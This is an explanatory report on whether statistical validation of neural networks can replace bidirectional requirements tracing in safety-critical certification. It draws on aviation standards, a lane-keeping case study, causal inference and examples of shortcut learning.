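# Statistical validation of machine learning in safety-critical systems, and why it cannot replace proof against requirements

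## What safety engineers ask of software, and how a learned component is made and tested

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner's flight controls or a car's brakes, is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Before such a system enters service, a third party often has to certify in writing that it meets specified requirements. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must do, or must never do, under stated conditions. For the software in these systems, engineers have developed a practice of tracing every requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, and every part of the design back to a requirement. Standards call this bidirectional traceability.

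Programmers write the rules of ordinary software deductively, as code, whereas machine learning generates rules inductively from data (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*). A learned component is a part of a system that got its behaviour from such training. In this report, it is usually a neural network that no longer changes once it is in use. Its developers mostly judge it by statistical validation, which means running it on sample data and measuring how often, or how closely, its outputs match the expected ones. How far that measurement can replace tracing is still an open question for anyone who wants to use a neural network in an aircraft, a car or a hospital.

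### A train door, from hazard to code and back

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work in safety engineering. Engineers identify the hazards, judge how likely and how serious they are, choose measures against them, turn those measures into safety requirements, design the system to meet the requirements, and then check the result.

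One hazard on a passenger train is that an exterior door opens while the train is moving and somebody falls out. The US Federal Railroad Administration (2014) proposed new rules to limit the number and severity of injuries from the use and operation of train doors, and completed them as *Passenger Train Exterior Side Door Safety* (2015). The standard measure against doors opening in motion is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks one action while some other condition holds. The requirement on it might read *doors shall not open above 5 km/h*.

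That wording is a simplification, but the number has a counterpart in a real regulation, the same agency's *Texas Central Railroad High-Speed Rail Safety Standards* (2020), written for a single planned railway in Texas. Its section on doors, reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, requires door interlock sensors that detect the train's motion, with a nominal setting of 5 km/h. It also requires that an open passenger door prevent the train from developing traction.

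An engineer would now split the requirement into statements precise enough to program:

- **R1.** The doors shall not open when the speed is above 5 km/h.
- **R2.** The doors shall not open when the speed reading is invalid.
- **R3.** In all other cases the doors shall open when the crew requests it, and only then.

R2 is there because speed sensors break. Suppose a programmer then writes this:

```
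1   open_doors = request and speed_valid and speed_kmh <= 5.0
2   if depot_mode:
3       open_doors = request
```

An engineer can trace each requirement forwards to the code that implements it, and from there to at least one test. R1 leads to the comparison with 5.0 in line 1 and to two tests, which check that with a crew request the doors open at 5.0 km/h and stay shut at 5.1 km/h. R2 leads to `speed_valid` and to a test with the sensor disconnected. R3 leads to `request` and to a test in which nobody presses the button.

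Tracing backwards from the code to the requirements shows that every condition in line 1 has a requirement behind it, but lines 2 and 3 have none. Perhaps the programmer added them so that maintenance staff could open the doors in the depot without a working speed sensor. If `depot_mode` is ever on while the train is in service, the doors will open even at 200 km/h. The tests all pass because the testers derived them from R1 to R3, none of which mentions a depot. This is unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies. The team can delete the two lines, or it can write the missing requirement and send it back to the people who did the hazard analysis, who may well refuse it.

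*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that aviation developers trace in both directions so that they can justify each line of embedded code as the implementation of some requirement. A reviewer can easily check a three-line program by reading it, but may well miss a line that implements no requirement in a large one. Engineers therefore also measure structural coverage, by running the requirement-based tests and recording which parts of the code those tests exercise. For the door controller, the record would show that line 3 never ran, and somebody would have to explain why.

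The version that aviation applies to its most critical software is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Line 1 has three conditions, and four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are true and the doors open. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the doors stay shut. Line 2 needs a test with `depot_mode` on, but no test derived from the requirements would include that. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives three purposes for this rule. It makes testing of the code thorough. It forces people to write very detailed requirements, since tests derived from the requirements can only reach every branch of the code if the requirements have nearly the same branches. It also exposes code that the requirements do not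 account for.

Verification checks whether engineers built the system correctly, for example whether the doors stay shut at 5.1 km/h. Validation checks whether they built the right system, for example whether 5 km/h is the right limit, and whether the rule should hold if there is a fire on board while the train is still rolling into the platform. Tracing supports verification much better than validation. A complete set of links establishes that the code does what the written requirements say, but those requirements may be wrong. Rushby concluded from incident reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. His evidence is limited to failures serious enough to produce a public report, since manufacturers do not publish their internal data. Still, it suggests that the discipline catches coding mistakes well but can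 miss mistakes in the requirements.

### Rates for failure conditions, levels for software

The limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. People often quote this number in arguments about AI in aviation, but it does not apply to software.

It applies to a *failure condition*, which is a state of affairs with an effect on the aircraft or the people in or around it, such as the loss of all pitch control. One or more failures or errors may contribute to it. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration matches the severity of each condition to a tolerable average probability per flight hour. Software has a separate scale. It comes from DO-178C, the main guidance document for airborne software, whose origins go back to 1982. According to Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, the 1992 edition tied each software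 level to the worst effect that anomalous behaviour of the software could have on an aircraft. Side by side, the two scales look like this:

| Worst effect | Tolerable probability of the failure condition, per flight hour | Level of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
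| Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slightly reduced margins, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No effect on safety | no target | E |

Rushby derives the figure of one in a billion from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, it has 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the whole fleet, each must have a probability of about 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹, per hour. Modern fleets are far bigger and fly more, but the figure is still used. The FAA treats it as an aid to engineering judgement, and a calculation that meets it is not always enough for approval.

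For physical parts, designers can reach such figures by redundancy. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't apply to two copies of the same program, because they contain the same mistakes and an input that defeats one will defeat the other. A programming mistake is also present from the first day, unlike wear in a bearing, and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives. As a result, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a page from a vendor in this field, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

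Exhaustive testing can solve the problem for a simple device. The FAA accepts that for complex systems it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may instead use *development assurance*, which means planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The assurance level sets how rigorous these actions must be, based on how severe the effects of a failure could be. By Rushby's count, the 1992 edition of the guidance set no objectives at level E, 28 at D, 57 at C, 65 at B and 66 at A. For some objectives, people independent of the development team had to check the work.

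So a level A certificate does not mean that anybody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. For statistical reasons, ordinary testing could reveal little about rates this low. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should make failure rarer. His answer, which builds on earlier research by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the extra work raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault. Confidence in conventional software rests heavily on requirements, links and reviews, with testing as one part.

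### How a neural network gets its behaviour

For some tasks, this approach fails at the first step. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that has to find a runway. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all kinds of weather and light, and through sensors that each have their own bias. Developers instead use images, perhaps millions of them, "betting that the data experience will complete the requirement capture". The usual method is supervised learning, in which the system learns from examples labelled with the right answers.

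The developers first collect example images, discard the bad ones, and have people mark the right answer on each, for instance by drawing a box around the runway. These answers are called labels. The developers then split the collection into a training set, a validation set and a test set.

Next they need a neural network, which consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, and outputs a number that depends on the total. Each layer's outputs feed the next layer. The network takes in the brightness values of an image and outputs a guess at the runway's position. Before training, the weights are typically random, so the guesses are useless.

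Training changes the weights. For each example the computer works out a *loss*, a number that is small when the output is close to the label and large when it is not. For *n* examples, the quantity to reduce is normally the average:

L(w) = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

where *w* stands for all the weights together. The computer calculates how L would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. Then it does this again, many times over.

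A model with one weight can show the arithmetic of a single training step. Its output is the weight times the input, and its loss is the square of the error. Suppose the input is 2, the label is 1 and the weight starts at 0.2. The output is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −2.4, so raising the weight will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.24 to 0.44. The output becomes 0.88, and the loss drops to about 0.014. A large network adjusts millions of weights or more at once in the same way.

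During development, the developers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings such as the number of layers. (Safety engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that the right system was built.) When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights, and only then do they test the network on held-out data that played no part in training. If the network finds the runway in 9,900 of 10,000 test images, its accuracy is 99%. Testing on unseen images rules out a network that has merely memorised its training set. But the test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so the score is an estimate of performance on more data of that kind. The score is also an average, so it can be high even if the network fails on every image of some rare kind.

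The National Academies observe that, for a learned component, the training examples take the place of the written specification. Nobody wrote a line in this procedure that means "find the runway". The procedure produces a long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement the way `speed_kmh <= 5.0` corresponds to R1.

### What "correlation" means in this debate

Critics of statistical validation often say that it shows "only correlation", meaning measured agreement between inputs, outputs and expected answers over a sample. They seldom mean the cross-correlation function familiar to electrical engineers, which slides one signal along another in time and records how well the two match at each shift.

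Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, use "correlation" for what is inside the model. They write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its logic "derives from learnt correlations, not from human‑authored requirements". Others use the word for the test result, the match between the model's outputs and the labels. This match need not be measured by the correlation coefficient, which would be a poor safety measure. A speedometer that always reads 3 km/h low has a perfect correlation coefficient of 1 with the true speed, but on the train above it would let the doors open at 8 km/h. Developers normally report measures such as accuracy and average error, both of which would reveal that fault.

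High agreement on a large, well-chosen sample is real evidence, and for a task like finding runways it may be the most direct evidence available. The door controller shows why safety engineers still hesitate to rely on it. The controller passed every test derived from its requirements while it still contained the depot lines, which were found only by tracing the code back to the requirements. A frozen network can have far more test results, but it has no lines to trace. Can measured agreement over a sample replace tracing requirements to code and code to requirements, and show both that a component meets each requirement wherever it is meant to operate and that it does nothing else?

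## Tracing requirements through a learned component: what reviews of the standards found

In 2019 the US standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint group to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. By early 2021 more than 500 people had joined, including staff of regulators, aircraft manufacturers and airlines, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (2021) by Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, three of the group's leaders. Before writing anything new, the group checked how far the existing standards could be applied to machine learning.

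SAE International published the result in April 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, better known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. The group compared the standards for aerospace software, hardware and whole systems with how developers typically build a learned component. It concluded that those standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the American and European regulators have both endorsed the concerns.

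The outcome was probably predictable. The announcement of the European edition, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*, gives the purpose as finding out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". But most of the people involved wanted to put neural networks into aircraft, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

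Vidot and colleagues summarise the European regulation as requiring systems to safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions, and they do not expect it to change. A neural network might well meet that requirement, but developers lack a way to demonstrate that it does. The standards they follow depend on tracing in both directions, and a learned component causes a different problem in each.

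### Forwards: from "detect a pedestrian" to an image

Gabreau and colleagues give pedestrian detection as an example of a function that is hard to specify. To program a requirement such as *detect every pedestrian within 50 metres*, somebody would have to write down which patterns of brightness in a camera image count as a pedestrian. The definition would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and a man carrying a mattress, and exclude a life-size photograph of a model on the side of a bus. The number of possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness has about 2.4 million digits. The door controller's R1 divides all possible speeds at exactly 5 km/h, but nobody knows how to write the corresponding boundary for images.

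Developers therefore skip this step and supply examples. Vidot and colleagues point out that this shifts the difficulty to describing the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work) as thoroughly as necessary, and then showing that the data represent it correctly and sufficiently. If the network passes a test on 10,000 images, it has given the right answer for those images, but any claim about other images depends on how well the sample represents them.

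### A lane-keeping requirement, traced down to four numbers

Requirements can be traced further forwards than this might suggest. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York started from a hazard on the road and worked down to requirements that a machine-learning developer can test. They chose a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker works out the car's position between them, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide.

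They began with a conventional requirement, under which the detector shall pass the detected lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible. A detector that got every second frame wrong could comply with it. They therefore designed a template that also asks for a measured quantity, a limit on it, the number of consecutive inputs over which the limit applies, a tolerable probability of failure and a level of confidence. With that they derived this chain:

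| Level | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Whole car | It stays inside the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row (failure probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour); the tracker does not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Limits on position error, on false and missed markings, and on runs of frames without a detection (fewer than 94) |
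| Neural network | Accuracy at least 0.889; recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910; precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995; mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

The hardest step is the one from runs of bad frames to an accuracy figure. One wrong frame does little harm, but a long run of them can take the car out of its lane. The team set the limit for 143 wrong frames in a row at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Successive frames look much alike, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely, and the team assumed that the chance of error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. If *p* is the chance of error in the first frame, their published result follows from multiplying all 143 chances together:

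p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This gives *p* < 0.027, and so an accuracy of at least 0.973.

The required accuracy depends almost entirely on the factor of 1.05. If errors in different frames were independent, the factor would be 1, and a network that was right in only 14% of frames would qualify. (The team's figure of 0.798 for runs without a detection is the one that independent frames give.) The formula also cannot literally describe how a detector fails, because the individual "probabilities" rise above 1 after about 75 frames. The team then relaxed the requirement from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They justified this by protective measures elsewhere in the design and results from offline validation, and left the full derivations to later work. The last requirement also has the wrong units, since a squared error is measured in square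 metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m it is supposed to protect.

These criticisms of the numbers are fair, but they also show a strength of the method. The team justified every link in the chain in writing, so a reviewer can see where the reasoning is weak. A reviewer who is given only an accuracy figure of 97% has no comparable reasoning to examine.

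The numbers above apply to one part of the operating domain, such as driving in sunshine. The York team then adds other parts, such as rain, each with its own requirements, until they cover all the conditions that could affect the network. Engineers record the attributes they leave out, such as air temperature, so that others can check the choice. They still have to recognise which attributes matter to the network, and the team expects to discover some of these only during the process.

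Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that meeting such thresholds is not enough. A network with a blind spot, caused for instance by a gap in the data, may fail every time the triggering input appears. Such failures "cannot be addressed through probabilistic guarantees alone", and developers have to find and eliminate them before the system goes into service. But the chain of requirements ends at four numbers that describe the network's outputs as a whole and do not identify individual blind spots.

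### Backwards: why no weight stands out

Vidot and colleagues describe a trained network as a complex mathematical expression that developers cannot trace to any functional requirement. A single weight typically contributes to the output for a great many images. It may help the network recognise children, cyclists and lamp posts, and changing it would shift many answers slightly, so developers cannot say which requirement it implements.

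As a result, nobody can use tracing to show that the implementation is complete, or to find unintended behaviour by looking for parts without a requirement. The depot lines in the door controller stood out because the code around them had requirements. In a neural network, no individual weight has a requirement, so the lack of one does not indicate unintended behaviour. If mislabelled images had taught a network to ignore people in dark coats at dusk, that behaviour would be somewhere in the weights, but tracing would not distinguish those weights from the rest.

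Structural coverage, the usual check on missed code, doesn't help either. Much simplified, the program that runs a trained network looks like this:

```
1   for W, b in layers:
2       x = relu(W @ x + b)
```

Initially, `x` is the image. Line 2 computes one layer from its weights `W` and added constants `b`, and `relu` replaces negative results with zero. Any image will run both lines, even a photograph of a blank wall. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore warn that one test case can give 100% coverage. For the door controller, full coverage required a test with `depot_mode` on, so incomplete coverage was a useful warning that this test was missing. Here the two lines would be the same for a network that finds runways and one that finds tumours, and only the numbers in `W` and `b` would differ.

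Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring coverage of neurons instead of lines of code. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered once a test input activates it strongly enough. A few ordinary images may be enough to cover every neuron, so later versions divide each neuron's range of activity into small intervals and count how many the tests reach. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a preliminary exploration of these intervals, in which adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the network fail) were spread throughout, while natural images were very sparse. A team could therefore raise its coverage score substantially without learning much about the images the network will receive in use. Even a better measure would not fully replace structural coverage of code, because an unexercised neuron does not indicate a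 missing requirement the way an unexercised line of code can.

### Treating the data as the requirements

If links cannot usefully end at the weights, they need another endpoint. In a contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, Borg, Englund and Durán suggested ending them at a "safety cage" around the network, at a version of its interior that humans can interpret, or at the examples used to train and test it. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), by Banks and Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, develops the last option in detail.

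In conventional development, engineers break a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do, into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Nobody writes low-level requirements for a neural network. Banks and Ashmore propose that the training data take their place. They take seven properties that reviewers of aviation software look for in low-level requirements and turn them into nine areas in which reviewers would need confidence in the data. For example, the data should reflect the intent of the high-level requirement, be sufficient, consistent and free of bias, and include both normal and abnormal conditions.

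One example is a fictional drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground, where the usual switch on the wheels would not work. A network takes readings of height, acceleration and airspeed, and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. During a very smooth landing in wet conditions, stray reflections may make the laser altimeter read high while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The readings then look like flight, but the label is "landing". More training on the same readings may not solve this, and the designers may have to add another sensor. A review of the data can reveal such a problem before anyone trains a network, so it partly serves as a requirements review.

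It cannot do all of it, because R1 applies to every speed above 5 km/h, while a labelled example specifies the answer for only one input. The network's output for the inputs in between also depends on its structure and on the learning algorithm, as Banks and Ashmore acknowledge. Different networks can fit the same examples while implementing different rules. Developers may also accept a network that gets 99% of its training data right, but if each example is a requirement, that network violates one in every hundred.

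Banks and Ashmore think current practice can adequately satisfy only two of five general principles of software safety for machine learning: identifying safety requirements for the whole system and matching the level of confidence to the risk. It falls short on preserving the intent of requirements as engineers break them down, showing that the software satisfies them, and identifying hazards that the software itself introduces.

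A more modest repair is to label the data for tracing. In a report for the same laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest grouping the examples that relate to a particular cause of a hazard, using tags that play no part in training. A team could tag all its images of pedestrians at night in the rain, check that there are enough of them, and report the network's score on them separately, so that a bad result is not lost in a good average. But they warn that this may not give confidence that the network handles such cases completely, since it is probably impossible to trace them to anything specific inside it. Under European guidance, developers should also document how each version of a model came from its data and training runs, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. This helps investigators find the cause of an anomaly after it has appeared, but it does not show what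 else the network does.

### Accurate models and traceable models

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) distinguishes between accuracy and traceability. A model is *accurate* to the extent that its answers agree with the real-world answers, and *traceable* to the extent that it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning establishing that an answer is correct or justified. Some of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a good score and a good explanation as the same kind of evidence. Ladkin also calls a subject area *precise* if its questions have determinate answers, and *vague* if they do not. Whether a train is moving faster than 5 km/h is a precise question, and whether a medical scan looks normal is a vague one.

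A model can be accurate without being traceable, and the reverse is also possible. A network that agrees with expert radiologists on nearly every scan may be accurate, but it isn't traceable if it gives no reasons. A door controller with a limit mistakenly set to 50 km/h could print every step of its reasoning and still be wrong. Statistical validation measures accuracy, and even a perfect test score does not make a model traceable.

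Ladkin's traceability applies to individual answers rather than to the two-way links between requirements and code. He imagines a model for medical scans that lists the anatomical structures it has identified and the areas it flags as concerning, so that a doctor can check them. The model's weights would still not be linked to requirements. Somebody would also have to establish that the stated reasons actually produced the answer. Gabreau and colleagues list this as an open challenge, and add that machine-learning models rely on correlation while explanations need causality.

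Ladkin thinks accuracy may be all that matters for safety, provided that it holds for every input the system can meet within its operating limits. If so, tracing is valuable as a way to establish accuracy for all those inputs, and another method that did the same could replace it. Test results alone establish accuracy only on a sample. Ladkin notes that statistical techniques could in theory be used to evaluate safety-related software but remain controversial.

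### Conventional assurance relies on samples too

A supporter of machine learning might fairly reply that ordinary software has never met this standard either. The tests for R1 tried only two of the speeds a train can reach. People draw the links between requirements and code, and they can make mistakes. A level A certificate does not rest on a measured failure rate, and Bloomfield and colleagues call the reliability of traditional software an already difficult problem. Confidence in conventional software also comes from experience and expert judgement, so it too is inferred from a limited number of cases.

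The missing definition of a pedestrian is a problem with the task, so a programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would face it too. If a neural network finds more pedestrians than any hand-written program does, a regulator who insists on full tracing may end up with the worse detector.

This is a good argument against the claim that tracing gives certainty, but it does not show that the two kinds of evidence are equally strong. Two tests are enough for R1 because a reviewer can read line 1 of the program and see that the same comparison applies at 6 km/h and at 200 km/h. The tests check that the line works, and by reading it the reviewer can extend the result to all other speeds. A neural network has no such line to read, so the reviewer must rely on a statistical argument to extend the result from the tested images to the rest.

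Tracing also makes faults easier to locate. If the doors open at 5.1 km/h, an engineer can find and correct the comparison, then work out which other tests the change could affect. Developers usually correct a network by retraining it, which may change any of its weights, so earlier test results may no longer be valid. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore require the team to repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation.

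There is some experimental evidence that linking requirements to code helps developers. In Antoniol and colleagues' collection, Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people did real programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with these links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. In a follow-up on 24 open-source projects, the completeness of tracing was significantly related to the number of defects in a component. However, careful teams may be better at both tracing and avoiding defects, and neither study gives a failure rate for certified software.

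Tracing also lets reviewers search for functions that aren't in the requirements. A reviewer can find the `depot_mode` code without knowing that the train will visit a depot, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs would have to think of trying `depot_mode`.

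## Why agreement between inputs and outputs does not reveal the rule a model follows

Suppose a team tests a car's braking network on 10,000 images. Half show a person on a marked crossing, where the car should brake. The other half show an empty road with no crossing, where the car should drive on. The network gets every image right. It may have learned to brake for a person, but a network that had learned to brake for a crossing would get the same score.

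A person and a crossing can combine in four ways, and the test contains only two of them. Four different rules fit it perfectly:

| Rule | Person on a crossing (5,000 images) | Neither (5,000 images) | Person, no crossing (no images) | Crossing, no person (no images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person | brake | drive on | brake | drive on |
| Brake for a crossing | brake | drive on | drive on | brake |
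| Brake only for both together | brake | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| Brake for either | brake | drive on | brake | brake |

Under two of these rules, the car would hit somebody who steps out between parked cars. Ten million more images from the same source would not distinguish between the rules. This is a small case of underspecification, where many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. If five features always appeared together instead of two, there would be 30 untested combinations, and more than a billion rules would fit. The test score does not exclude any of those rules, although most are bizarre and training is unlikely to produce them.

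The team could fix this test by adding images of people away from crossings, but only if somebody thinks of crossings first, just as somebody had to think of the depot when testing the train doors.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

- **Association**, written P(y | x): how likely is y in the cases where we observe x?
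- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if somebody sets x, whatever its value would otherwise have been?
- **Counterfactual**, written P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely would y have been with x instead?

A held-out score measures the association between a model's outputs and the labels. It does not show whether the car would still brake if somebody removed the crossing, because that would be an intervention.

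The levels can give opposite answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure.

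A drug can look effective in patient records even if giving it to everybody would lower survival. Out of 10,000 patients, 2,900 get the drug and 74% of them survive, while only 32% of the other 7,100 survive. If health officials gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The treated patients do better in the records because doctors mostly give the drug to those with the best chances. A counterfactual question would be whether the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had got the drug, and about 98% of them would not have.

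Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate all of this because they had invented the mechanism. They describe such mechanisms as *structural causal models*, in which each variable is a function of some of the other variables and random background factors. People who study a real disease usually have only the records. The *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer some questions on the next level.

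Associations alone never determine the result of every intervention. Whatever the true model is, another model produces exactly the same observations but gives a different result under some intervention. For example, if the variables in the true model depend on each other, a second model can use a single hidden factor to set them all. The observations stay the same, but changing one variable no longer affects the others. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities.

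The proof assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and that no variable causes itself through a loop. A car that brakes changes what its camera records next, so an engineer would have to treat each moment as a separate variable. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a model in which one variable simply copies another, because experiments then also answer every counterfactual question about the two.

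Despite the theorem, researchers can often work out the effect of an intervention from observational data if they add causal assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables may influence which. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out" expresses the need for such assumptions.

### A shortcut that wins the test

In practice, two features seldom match as perfectly as the person and the crossing did above. Suppose that half the images in a new collection show a person in the road. The presence of a crossing agrees with the label in 98% of the images. The person's visible outline, which the car should react to, agrees with the label in only 95%, because people are sometimes half hidden or hard to see in the dark. The crossing is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no stable connection with it.

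On a held-out test from the same source, the crossing rule scores 98% and the person rule 95%, so a team that selects the model with the best score will select the wrong rule. A larger test makes the wrong choice more likely. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the person rule will still score higher by chance in about one in twelve tests of 100 images, but almost never in tests of 1,000.

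Suppose the car goes to a town where people cross anywhere, so the presence of a crossing doesn't help predict whether somebody is in the road. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. The accuracy of the crossing rule falls to 50%, no better than a coin toss, while the person rule stays at 95%.

Even a record of performance in service might not expose the problem, if it consisted only of an average. If a share *q* of all driving takes place in towns like this, the accuracy of the crossing rule is

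0.98 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q

This stays above 0.95 until *q* reaches 6.25%. If one trip in twenty were to such a town, the crossing rule would still have the better average, at 95.6%, although it would be wrong on half the images there. Researchers have found real networks relying on shortcuts.

### What moves the model, and what causes the hazard

People who object that a network "only learns correlations" often confuse two causal questions. The first is which features of the image make the network brake. The second is whether, in the world, those features cause the hazard or at least have a lasting connection to it.

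Engineers can investigate the question about the model directly, because they have the network and can run it. They can paint the crossing out of an image and check whether the output changes. The hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning from this intervention, because it applies to people who lack the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that somebody who has the mechanism can compute or simulate any causal answer about it. However, each run covers only one image, as in any test of a network.

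Running the network shows how its predictions depend on its inputs, but not how changing those inputs in the world would affect the outcome. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict survival in the drug example from the treatment record alone. If an engineer changes the entry "drug given" from no to yes, the predicted chance of survival rises from 32% to 74%. This is a correct finding about the network, but if the hospital acted on it and gave the drug to everyone, the network would predict 74% survival when only 25% of patients would survive.

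In a camera image, a person in the road causes some of the pixels, not the other way around. The output of a dependable network depends on those pixels and not on whatever usually surrounds people in the training images.

### When prediction is enough

A supporter of statistical validation can reply that a braking network only has to give the right answer, not explain why people cross roads. If the images in use come from the same source as the test images, any feature that predicts the label is useful, whether or not it is a cause. The hospital's figure of 74% was also correct for as long as the doctors kept to their old habits.

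Good evidence supports this reply. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. Each dataset contained several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. They compared models that used every available feature with models that used only features with a causal influence on the target. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Recent learning methods designed around causality did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

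*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) suggests that models with all the features did better because some non-causal features were stable across the domains, while the relationship between several of the causal features and the target changed. If so, the assumptions behind causal methods did not hold in these data, and the experiment does not show how well the methods work when they do. Either way, the results are average accuracies under the shifts that happened to occur in 16 datasets. The crossing rule would also have the higher average accuracy in such a comparison if towns without crossings made up less than about 6% of the data.

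So the reply suffices if the conditions of use stay the same as those of the test and only the average matters. A system that recommends films nearly meets both conditions. A shuttle bus on a fixed route might nearly meet the first, but someone would need evidence other than a test score to show that the route will not change. Even a small change can matter. The National Academies describe a drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions easily outperformed the trained drones.

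### Rare events, and golf on the moon

*AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), a position paper from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial installations, argues that high-risk industries have the least data on the conditions that matter, which are not the average ones. Serious accidents are rare, partly because engineers design against them, so there are few records of them. Predictions are therefore most uncertain in the situations where a wrong one can be catastrophic. Models that fit complicated data well also tend to be opaque, which makes it harder to find their mistakes without waiting for failures.

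Their example is a data-driven golf caddy, which can learn from about 8,500 simulated tournament shots which club to suggest for each distance. On Earth, the longest shots come from a club that launches the ball low with little backspin. This advice would be wrong on the moon. There is almost no atmosphere there, so spin has no effect on the flight, and the club with the highest launch angle (up to 45°) sends the ball farthest. The pitching wedge, which gives the shortest shots on Earth, gives the longest on the moon. The equations of flight predict this reversal, which no number of shots on Earth would reveal directly.

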